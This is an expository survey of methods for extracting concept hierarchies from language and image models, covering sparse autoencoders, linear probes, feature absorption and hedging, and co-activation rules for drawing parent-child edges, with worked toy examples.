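# Extracting Concept Graphs from Language and Image Models

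## What a concept graph is and what it can be a graph of

In a concept graph, each node is a concept and each edge is a stated relation between two concepts, such as "a corgi is a dog" or "an eye is part of a face". People have long drawn such graphs by hand. More recently, researchers have tried to extract them from the internals of trained neural networks, including language models and image diffusion models, hoping to find out how a model has organised what it learned in training. But a graph extracted this way may instead reflect the data or the extraction procedure.

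*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. A concept in this sense need not have a human name, though most research is limited to concepts that have one.

### Nodes, edges and two kinds of hierarchy

Most graphs in this literature are hierarchies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) defines a concept hierarchy graph as a directed acyclic graph. Its edges are arrows (directed), and following them never leads back to the starting node (acyclic). Each arrow runs from a parent, which is the more general concept or the whole, to a child, which is the more specific concept or the part. A node may have several parents, so "guide dog" can sit under both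 "dog" and "working animal". The graph also omits redundant edges. If "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" leads to "corgi", there is no direct arrow from "animal" to "corgi".

The is-a relation ("a corgi is a dog") and the part-whole relation ("an eye is part of a face") both produce trees and are easy to confuse. Whatever is true of all dogs is true of corgis, but what is true of a face, such as having two eyes, need not be true of an eye. The relations also differ in how concepts occur together in data. Any picture that contains a corgi contains a dog, so with is-a the child implies the parent. With part-whole, the parent tends to imply the child, since a picture of a whole car nearly always contains a wheel, but a picture of a wheel need not contain a car. A procedure that looks for "child implies parent" will therefore put corgi under dog correctly, but it may put car under wheel.

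Authors do not always distinguish kinds from parts. The definition that Grandien and colleagues use allows "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", though a racket is neither a kind of tennis nor, strictly, a part of it. The direction of the arrows also varies. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) links a cat's face to its eyes in graphs from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and calls the parts the "parents".

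### Where the activations come from

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. For any one input, the chain produces a list of numbers at each internal point, called the activation at that point.

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of *d* numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each layer adds two things to the list at every position. An attention block brings in information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. For position *i* in layer *l*:

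$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the lists at all positions up to *i*. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and often take their activations from it. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model yields three hundred activations, one per token per layer.

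A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. During training, the developers mix each image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$. *Denoising* is the network's task: it learns to turn a noisier version back into a cleaner one. *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) gives the mixture at step *t* as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* grows. On a common schedule of a thousand steps, the weight on the original picture ends below one per cent. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the denoising network many times over, usually with a text prompt to guide it, and each pass leaves the picture a little cleaner. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this as a refinement of coarse structure into fine detail. An activation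 from a diffusion model thus needs one more label than an activation from a language model: the noise level, or timestep, at which the network computed it.

A single neuron, which is one number in an activation, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than their activations have numbers. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as unproven for large language models, but it has led researchers to look for nodes among the directions in activation space. A feature is a direction or unit that is extracted from activations and taken to stand for one concept. The survey's definition is stricter. It requires a feature to both predict the concept's presence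 and have a causal effect on it, so giving a direction a plausible label is not enough.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a larger model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that many later studies use. For an activation *x* with *d* numbers and a dictionary of *n* features, with *n* usually much larger than *d*:

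$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix with *n* rows, which gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, in the second line, has one column of *d* numbers per feature, which is the feature's direction. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus a weighted sum of *K* directions. The loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make it small over many activations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

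An older version sets negative scores to zero instead of using TopK, and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, a constant times the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero, but it also shrinks the rest.

Neither loss has a term for concepts or for parent-child relations between them. Good reconstruction does not guarantee good nodes either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with *K* = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. A person or another language model names each feature afterwards by looking through the inputs on which it is most active.

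A toy case shows how a graph comes out of this. Let the activations have three numbers, let the offset be zero, and let the three features point along the three axes, with an encoder that simply reads off each coordinate. Four inputs give these values with *K* = 3:

| Input | Activation | "animal" | "dog" | "corgi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a corgi | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a poodle | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
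| a cat | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a teapot | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder reconstructs all four activations exactly, so the loss is zero. To build the graph, we draw an arrow from one feature to another whenever the first is active on every input that activates the second, and on at least one other input. "Animal" is active on three inputs, "dog" on two of those, and "corgi" on one of those two. Removing the redundant arrow from "animal" to "corgi" leaves animal → dog → corgi.

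If *K* is reduced to 2 without retraining the network, only the scores of 3 and 2 are kept for the corgi. The rebuilt activation is (3, 2, 0), the loss on that input is 1, and the "corgi" feature is never active, so its node disappears from the graph. Further training could bring the loss back to zero by turning the third direction towards (3, 2, 1), so that the "corgi" feature alone rebuilds the activation while "animal" and "dog" are inactive on that input. Researchers call this absorption. The node would then return, but without a parent. The graph also depends on the sample. If *K* is 3 again but the cat is removed, "animal" and "dog" are active on exactly the same inputs, so the rule cannot be used to determine which is more general.

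### Data, model or method

An extracted graph may describe structure that is in the training data, that the model has learned and uses, or that the extraction method added. For example, Grandien and colleagues extracted graphs from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. One of their nodes is "pool", which has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it.

If the graph is read as a graph of the data, this is a fact about captions. English speakers use "pool" for both swimming pools and pool tables, so a count of caption words would put them under the same heading, even without a neural network.

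The model reading is the stronger claim that CLIP has formed an internal representation shared by swimming pools and billiard tables, and that its later computation depends on this representation. Removing the representation should then disrupt how CLIP processes both. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on language, which places visually different things close together because they share a word. This explanation combines the two readings, because the double meaning comes from the data and the model learns it.

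The method alone could also produce the same graph. Suppose a feature is active on 95 per cent of all images, independently of the "billiards" and "swimming pool" features. It will then be active on about 95 per cent of the images where either of those features is active. A rule that makes one feature the parent of another whenever it is active on at least 90 per cent of the other's images will make this feature the parent of both, and of nearly every other feature. Someone who looks at a few of its images and happens to find swimming pools and billiard tables might then label it "pool".

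These claims need different evidence. To test whether the graph describes the data, one would look for its structure in the data directly and then change the data. A model trained on captions in which nobody calls billiards "pool" should lose the grouping.

If the graph is meant to describe the model, it should differ from the graph that the same procedure gives on a copy with random weights. A difference would show that training affected the graph, but not that the model relies on the structure it shows. Testing that requires steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs. If "pool" stands above "billiards" in the model's processing, then removing "pool" should change what the model does with billiards, and more so than removing an unrelated direction of similar size. Even a clear effect would not show that the whole graph is correct. Barez and colleagues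 note, for example, that a direction that turns a language model's refusals on and off need not be the only way, or the complete way, in which the model represents refusal.

Testing whether a graph's structure comes from the extraction method requires controls, in which the extraction is repeated where the structure of interest is certainly absent or certainly present. One could shuffle each feature's activations across the inputs, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys any real tendency of features to be active together. A feature active on 95 per cent of inputs would keep all its children after shuffling, which would show that its links to them can arise from its frequency alone.

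Agreement with a human taxonomy is weak evidence about whether a concept graph describes the model or its training data. People describe the world with roughly the categories that taxonomists wrote down, so the data contain that structure, and a model that learned the data well probably contains much of it too. A graph that puts corgis under dogs could therefore describe either one, and a method that relies on word frequencies might also produce it.

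### From taxonomies to generative models

People built concept hierarchies by hand long before they tried to extract them. WordNet, an English database begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, links nouns by is-a and part-whole relations and is still a standard reference hierarchy. From the 1990s on, computational linguists built taxonomies automatically from text, at first by searching for phrases that signal an is-a relation, like "dogs such as corgis". Those graphs describe text, not the inside of a model. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extracted graphs from the internal layers of image classifiers, the networks that assign a picture to a category.

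The Visual Concept Connectome builds a graph for one category at a time, such as "tow truck". It takes a set of tow truck pictures and divides each into regions by clustering the network's own activations, starting at the deepest chosen layer and subdividing the regions as it moves back towards the input. It then clusters again, separately in each layer, to group similar regions from different pictures, and the centre of each group is a node. To find the edges, the method nudges the activation in an earlier layer towards an earlier concept and tests whether the later activation moves closer to a later concept. The edge's weight is the share of the later concept's image regions where this happens. In the tow truck graph for a network called VGG16, "wheel" and "asphalt" in one layer have edges to "wheel on the road" in the next.

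This relation means "contributes to", rather than "is a" or "is part of". The method only allows arrows from earlier layers to later ones, so the absence of cycles is not evidence about the network.

Kowal and colleagues tested whether the graph reflects the model's behaviour. Across 50 categories from the image collection ImageNet, they suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, which is good evidence for the nodes. For the edges, they found that concepts with stronger paths to the category tend to have image regions that score higher for it. This correlation supports the weights taken together but does not establish any single edge. They also used the graphs to examine mistakes, such as when the network ResNet50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts,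 while the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer on.

Researchers have since applied the idea to generative models, largely with sparse autoencoders. A classifier's categories are known in advance, so each can have its own graph. A model that can write or draw almost anything has no such list, so researchers must first decide what the nodes are.

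## Choosing the nodes

Researchers can write down a list of concepts and look for each one in the activations, or they can train a dictionary and use its features as the concepts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, describes listed concepts as inputs to a method and discovered concepts as its outputs.

### A list or a dictionary

The usual tool for finding a listed concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on activations. To find "dog", a researcher collects activations $x$ from inputs with and without dogs, then fits a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for inputs with dogs and negative for the others. The direction $w$ serves as the node. The researcher knows the node's name from the start and can measure the probe's error rate on further labelled inputs.

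A probe cannot find a concept that nobody listed. If the list comes from WordNet, every node will be a WordNet concept, so a match between the nodes and WordNet is not evidence about the model. A probe can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

A dictionary needs no labels and can find concepts nobody expected. *Position* suggests using one to search for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict health outcomes. Dictionaries have done less well with concepts researchers already know. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, cite one comparison in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at both detecting and steering concepts, and another in which they did worse than linear probes even when the probes had very few training examples. *Position* accepts such results but argues that they are irrelevant to finding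 unknown concepts.

A dictionary may also return units that no person would name. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a feature that was active on 20 per cent of their test tokens, but they could find no meaning for it by looking at those tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of these very frequent features from the activations and retrained the dictionary, and few new ones appeared. This suggests that the features come from the model's activations and are not faults of the training procedure. Grandien and colleagues require every node to be a concept that people can understand. This is sensible for a graph that people will read, but the graph may omit things that the model represents.

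### Settings that decide which nodes exist

The first step is to choose a layer. Sun and colleagues tracked the frequently active features through a language model and found that they concern the structure of the text in early layers, its meaning in the middle layers and the upcoming output in the last layers. This suggests looking for a graph of animals in the middle layers, though the study covered only frequent features. The token position matters too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, names the first letter of a word. Past layer 17, changing the activation at the word itself had little effect on the answer, because attention had already copied the letter to the position where the model answers. In a diffusion model, the noise level also matters, because high noise leaves little fine detail for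 a dictionary to learn from.

The text or images used for training affect which features a dictionary learns, because the loss is an average over them. A feature for something that rarely occurs lowers that average little. One of the dictionaries in *Feature Hedging*, whose training text contained web code, has a feature for links to CSS files, which set the styling of web pages. Nothing in novels would have led a dictionary to learn that feature. Passage length matters too, since a dictionary trained on passages of 128 tokens cannot learn a concept that only becomes apparent after several pages.

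If a layer has some right number of concepts, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) supposes, a dictionary with fewer features than that will leave some concepts without a node or make several share one. If the dictionary has more, some features are never active or several stand for the same concept. Zhang and Wang found an example of duplication in a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the language model Pythia-160M. One feature was active on 316 tokens, where it responded to "the", and another on 57, where it responded to possessives such as "whose". They were active together on only 7 tokens, so a researcher would naturally make them two nodes. But their directions were similar, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way, so the two nodes may be duplicates in their effect on the later layers.

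The number of active features, *K* in the TopK version, changes what each node covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma 2. For each letter, they took the feature closest to a linear probe for "starts with this letter" and measured its precision (how often the word starts with that letter when the feature is active) and recall (the share of words starting with that letter that activate the feature). Dictionaries with few active features had high precision and low recall, while those with many had low precision and high recall. The best balance came at roughly 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second. No dictionary matched the probe. The results also varied by letter, and the researchers warn against treating these ranges as a general optimum.

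### How features get their names

With thousands of features to name, researchers often have a language model read the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and write a label. They then test the label by having a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new inputs.

For image models, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, then uses the learned features as concepts and names them from a large vocabulary. CLIP represents words and pictures in the same space, so a program can compare a feature's direction with each word and choose the nearest. This method returns a name even when no word fits well.

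A label can pass its test and still be wrong. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. If the examples used to label the feature happen to show only Socrates, the label will be "Socrates". A random sample of new tokens will probably contain neither kind of mention. If so, the judge correctly predicts "not active" every time, and the label gets a perfect score.

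Zhang and Wang avoid this by choosing the test inputs by how active the feature is on them. The judge sees three inputs, one each from the feature's low, middle and high range, and ranks them by activation using only the label. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the judge found the exact order 64.1 per cent of the time for most features, but only 61.8 per cent for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of the total activation. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of dictionary. The distance of both figures from 100 per cent matters more for a graph, because it shows that the labels, though informative, leave out a good deal of what the features do.

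Labels also tend to be broader than the examples support. A feature whose strongest examples are all words beginning with S will get the label "starts with S", which implies that the feature is active on every such word. But the examples include only words that activate the feature, so they don't show whether other words beginning with S fail to activate it.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature in one dictionary often splits into several narrower features in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best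 two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the probe's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted a split. This kind of splitting does little harm, since the two features have clear labels and together cover the letter. Whether to draw one node or two depends on the purpose of the graph.

Absorption, which left "corgi" without a parent in the earlier toy case, is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation is $f_1$ for other S-words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". The dictionary has one feature for each concept, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the general concept the specific feature takes over:

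$$\text{encoder: } e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\quad e_2 = f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } d_1 = f_1,\quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On the word "short", the "starts with S" feature has the value $z_1 = e_1 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$ and the "short" feature has the value $z_2 = 1$. The rebuilt activation is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exactly right whatever $\delta$ is. The reconstruction loss therefore has no preference between these solutions, but the sparsity penalty does. If "short" occurs with probability $p_{11}$ and other S-words with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of the two values is

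$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". Many training procedures hold the decoder directions to length 1, which raises $z_2$ at full absorption to $\sqrt{2}$, still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

The proof covers only this family of solutions, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also trained a small dictionary on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one concept could occur only with another, more general one, the dictionary absorbed the general concept into the specific one and left the other two intact. A weaker form of this absorption appeared even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time.

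They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary looks like a good "starts with S" node, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's is, but on "short" it is about five times as active as feature 6510 is when active, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had no significant effect when the researchers first subtracted the probe's direction from it, so the feature was carrying the first letter as well as the word.

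To measure how common this is, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the relevant letter features. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction partly aligned with the probe's. Every dictionary they tested had such cases, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features together produce the effect or where the general feature is weakened but still active. This evidence comes from a single spelling task in small language models, but Grandien and colleagues have since found absorption in dictionaries trained on visual data.

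In a graph, "starts with S" and "short" would both remain as nodes with sensible labels, but the edge between them could vanish. Absorption is also hard to check for, because the researchers found the gaps using a labelled probe for each letter, and a concept that nobody listed has no probe. They suggest that the mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without labels and perhaps help recover the hierarchy, though a mismatch can have other causes.

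### Hedging in small dictionaries

Larger dictionaries have more absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that small ones have a different fault, which they call feature hedging. If a dictionary has too few features for the concepts in the activations, and those concepts are correlated, a feature will mix in part of a concept that has no feature of its own.

Their simplest example has a single feature and two concepts, which we can call "dog" and "corgi". A fifth of the inputs show a dog that is not a corgi, 5 per cent show a corgi and the rest show neither. The activation is $f_1$ for other dogs and $f_1 + f_2$ for corgis. Ideally the feature would point along $f_1$ and ignore what is special about corgis. Suppose instead that it points at an angle $\theta$ away from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. With no offset and the same direction in the encoder and decoder, the expected reconstruction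 error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$ and falls to a minimum of 0.038 where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The best direction therefore contains about 0.24 times as much "corgi" as "dog". A one-feature dictionary trained with these probabilities had a ratio of about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the tilted feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before. The tilt can also lead to a wrong label. The feature has a value of about 1.20 on corgis and 0.97 on other dogs, so its strongest examples will all be corgis. Someone who names it from those examples will call it "corgi" even though it is active on every dog.

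Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one picks up a negative amount of the other, and if they tend to occur together, it picks up a positive amount. A strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the positive case when the correlation is weak. When the concepts were independent, the feature did not mix in the other concept, but the dictionary's offset absorbed part of the missing concept.

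To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old features had been mixing in concepts that now had their own features, their directions should move along those of the new features. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the movement along random directions. In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but it never fell to zero. The CSS feature mentioned earlier came from a similar test with one added feature. The old feature that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files, and it had apparently partly represented CSS before the addition.

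Enlarging a dictionary therefore leaves its general nodes less mixed with their children, but creates gaps in the general nodes where those children apply. Shrinking the dictionary has the opposite effect.

### Whether any node is basic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would find the model's true features, as some researchers had hoped. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

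To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction contained information that dictionary had lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the new feature could replace one or more old ones. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched, with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2.

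Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some concepts as well as merging others.

Some features in the larger dictionaries each matched several features in a smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Suppose the inputs are pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. Six features, one for each colour and shape, would describe every picture with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", would need only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they add no information.

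To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary, treating them as if they were activations. It rebuilt each feature from about four parts, drawn from a new dictionary of 2,304. The "Einstein" feature broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the "Android operating system" feature into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. A language model given only the labels of a feature's parts picked the correct feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

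This is good evidence that the "Einstein" feature is not atomic, but weaker evidence about how the model represents Einstein. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The multiple-choice test was fairly easy, since the wrong answers were random features and a hint such as "scientist" would often be enough to identify the right one. The "capital E" part also looks very much like absorption, in which a specific feature carries the first letter of its word, as "short" did. If so, the training penalty rather than the model may have combined some of the parts.

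Leask and colleagues chose the number of parts, 2,304, and a different number could give different parts, so these are not the model's basic concepts either. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, though they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the dictionaries. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the two autoencoders together and penalizes features that the second one can easily rebuild from shared parts, which should push the first dictionary towards features that do not break down into such parts. Zhang and Wang keep the goal of one feature per concept but define it relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. The researcher has to supply that set, and so still makes a form of the choice that a dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

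Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A graph of dog breeds needs a dictionary large enough to have features for breeds, while a graph of broad topics may be clearer with a smaller one. If "corgi" has no children in the graph, the dictionary may just have been too small to divide corgis further.

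## Drawing edges from features that fire together

Once researchers have chosen the nodes, they usually draw the edges by counting how often two features are active on the same input (co-activation). In the toy graph of animals, a parent had to be active on every input that activated its child. Real features are noisier, so researchers require the parent to be active on only a threshold fraction of those inputs.

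Suppose a possible parent *p* is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, a possible child *c* on 200, and both together on 190. Then

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad P(c \mid p) = \frac{190}{1000} = 0.19$$

If the rule requires $P(p \mid c)$ to be at least 0.9 and $P(c \mid p)$ to be below, say, 0.5, we draw an arrow from *p* to *c*. The overlap is far too large to be chance, since two unrelated features with these frequencies would share only about 2 inputs. Without the limit on $P(c \mid p)$, two features that are active on almost the same inputs would each become the parent of the other, creating a cycle in the graph.

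### From counts to a graph

The version of this recipe that others have taken up comes from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. They worked with CLIP, which cuts each picture into square patches and computes an activation for each one. After smoothing the activations across patches that look alike, they trained a dictionary of 8,192 features, with about 12 active on each patch. Their estimate of $P(p \mid c)$ gives more weight to patches where the child is strongly active:

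$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{i:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(i)}{\sum_{i:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(i)}$$

Here $a_c(i)$ is the value of feature *c* on patch *i*. If *c* has a value of 2 on the 190 shared inputs and 0.5 on the other ten, the estimate rises from 0.95 to 380/385, or about 0.99. Weak activations, which are more likely to be noise, are therefore less likely to remove an edge.

Grandien and colleagues used the same formula to compare several kinds of dictionary, mostly with one activation for each whole picture. They took their counts over 500,000 pictures and set the threshold at 0.9. They dropped features active on fewer than 20 pictures, which were too rare for a reliable estimate. They also removed isolated groups in which the top node had fewer than five descendants, and any node whose children made up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary. Finally, they deleted each direct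 arrow that a longer path already implied. They describe no separate limit on the reverse probability, although a graph without cycles needs some way to handle near-duplicates.

The last step treats the relation as if it passed down a chain, as it does from animal to dog to corgi, but thresholded counts don't guarantee this. Suppose *a* is active on 900 of the 1,000 inputs where *b* is active, so *a* becomes the parent of *b*. Suppose *b* is active on 90 of the 100 inputs where *c* is active, so *b* becomes the parent of *c*. Those 90 inputs could all be among the 100 where *b* is active without *a*. The graph would then have a path from *a* down to *c* even if the two were never active together. One graph from Grandien and colleagues has angels under "birds", probably because of their wings. If "animal" were above "birds", the arrows would imply that angels are animals, even if the "animal"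 feature were never active on an angel.

### Edges that absorption deletes

The recipe depends on the parent being active wherever the child is, and absorption breaks exactly this pattern. In the example, suppose *c* takes over from *p* on 150 of the 190 inputs they shared. Only 40 shared inputs remain, and

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{40}{200} = 0.20$$

The edge disappears, although the concepts have not changed. With a threshold of 0.9, the edge needs 180 shared inputs, so losing only 11 of the original 190 to absorption would delete it. Weighting by activation can lower the estimate further. If *c* is twice as active on the inputs where it represents both features, the weighted estimate falls to 40/350, or about 0.11.

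The remaining overlap is still more than twenty times what chance would give, so the counts contain some evidence of the relation. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would restore the edge, but it would also make *p* a parent of every feature it accompanies at least a fifth of the time, including many for concepts that merely appear in the same pictures.

The choice of dictionary can even leave the graph empty. One of the six dictionaries that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature, subtracts its contribution from the activation, then picks the next feature to fit what is left. Once "corgi" has accounted for most of the activation from a picture of a corgi, little is left for "dog" to fit, so similar features are rarely active together. This dictionary rebuilt the activations best, leaving about 6 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with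 11 to 14 per cent for the others, but the recipe gave an empty graph. All six were trained on the same CLIP model, so a missing edge may reflect how the dictionary divides up an activation rather than a lack of structure in the model.

### Features that are almost always active

A high value of $P(p \mid c)$ can also arise with no relation at all, as with the very frequent feature that someone might mislabel "pool". Suppose such a feature, *u*, is active on 96,000 of the 100,000 inputs, independently of *c*. It will then be active on about 192 of the 200 inputs that activate *c*:

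$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{192}{200} = 0.96, \qquad P(c \mid u) = \frac{192}{96000} = 0.002$$

This unrelated feature has a higher score than the true parent. The limit on the reverse probability does not exclude the false edge, because a very frequent feature always has a low reverse probability with a rare one. Even a feature active on only 20 inputs would have about a 96 per cent chance of being assigned *u* as a parent.

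The error is to judge $P(p \mid c)$ without looking at how often *p* is active anyway. One correction is to divide by this base rate:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(p \mid c)}{P(p)}$$

The lift is 95 for the true parent (0.95/0.01) and 1 for the unrelated feature (0.96/0.96), which is exactly what independence predicts. However, lift is unfair to broad concepts. If the sample consists almost entirely of animal pictures, a perfect "animal" feature might be active on 96 per cent of them, and its lift over any child could not exceed 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A fairer measure is the share of the possible increase that actually occurs:

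$$\frac{P(p \mid c) - P(p)}{1 - P(p)}$$

This gives 0.95 for the true parent, 0 for the unrelated feature and 1 for the perfect "animal" feature. The score still needs a significance test, because a feature active on 96 per cent of inputs can be ruled out as a parent only on the other 4 per cent. If such a feature were unrelated to *c*, it would be active on all 200 of *c*'s inputs about three times in ten thousand. In a dictionary with 8,000 children like *c*, that would produce about two perfect scores by chance.

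Grandien and colleagues instead rely on their limit on the number of children, which is about 307 for a dictionary of 6,144 features. This removes *u*, which would have thousands of children. It may also remove a real parent, because they apply the limit before deleting redundant arrows, when every breed of dog still counts as a direct child of "animal". Features that are active less often than *u* can stay below the limit. A feature active on 70 per cent of inputs has about a 3.5 per cent chance of becoming the parent of an unrelated feature with only 20 activations. A few dozen such accidental children would look like an ordinary part of the graph.

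Sun and colleagues found that very frequent features often reflect something in the model's activations, so discarding them may lose information. Correcting for a feature's base rate keeps its node and removes only the edges that its frequency explains.

### Different relations with the same counts

A pair of features can pass every test above and still not be a kind and its category. The counts in the first example could have come from any of these pairs:

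| Relation | Child | Parent | Why the parent usually accompanies the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| is-a | corgi | dog | Every corgi is a dog |
| part-whole | turtle shell | turtle | A shell is usually on a turtle |
| topic | tennis racket | tennis | Pictures of rackets are usually about tennis |
| shared context | cow | field | People usually photograph cows in fields |

Wittenmayer and colleagues define a child as either a specialization or a part, so they accept both is-a and part-whole edges. They count how often features fire together on patches instead of whole pictures, mainly to avoid the edge from "field" to "cow", which they regard as an error. A patch that shows a cow's flank shows little of the field, so the two features should seldom be active on the same patch. But a patch of turtle shell is also a patch of turtle, so counting over patches doesn't distinguish part-whole edges from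 is-a edges.

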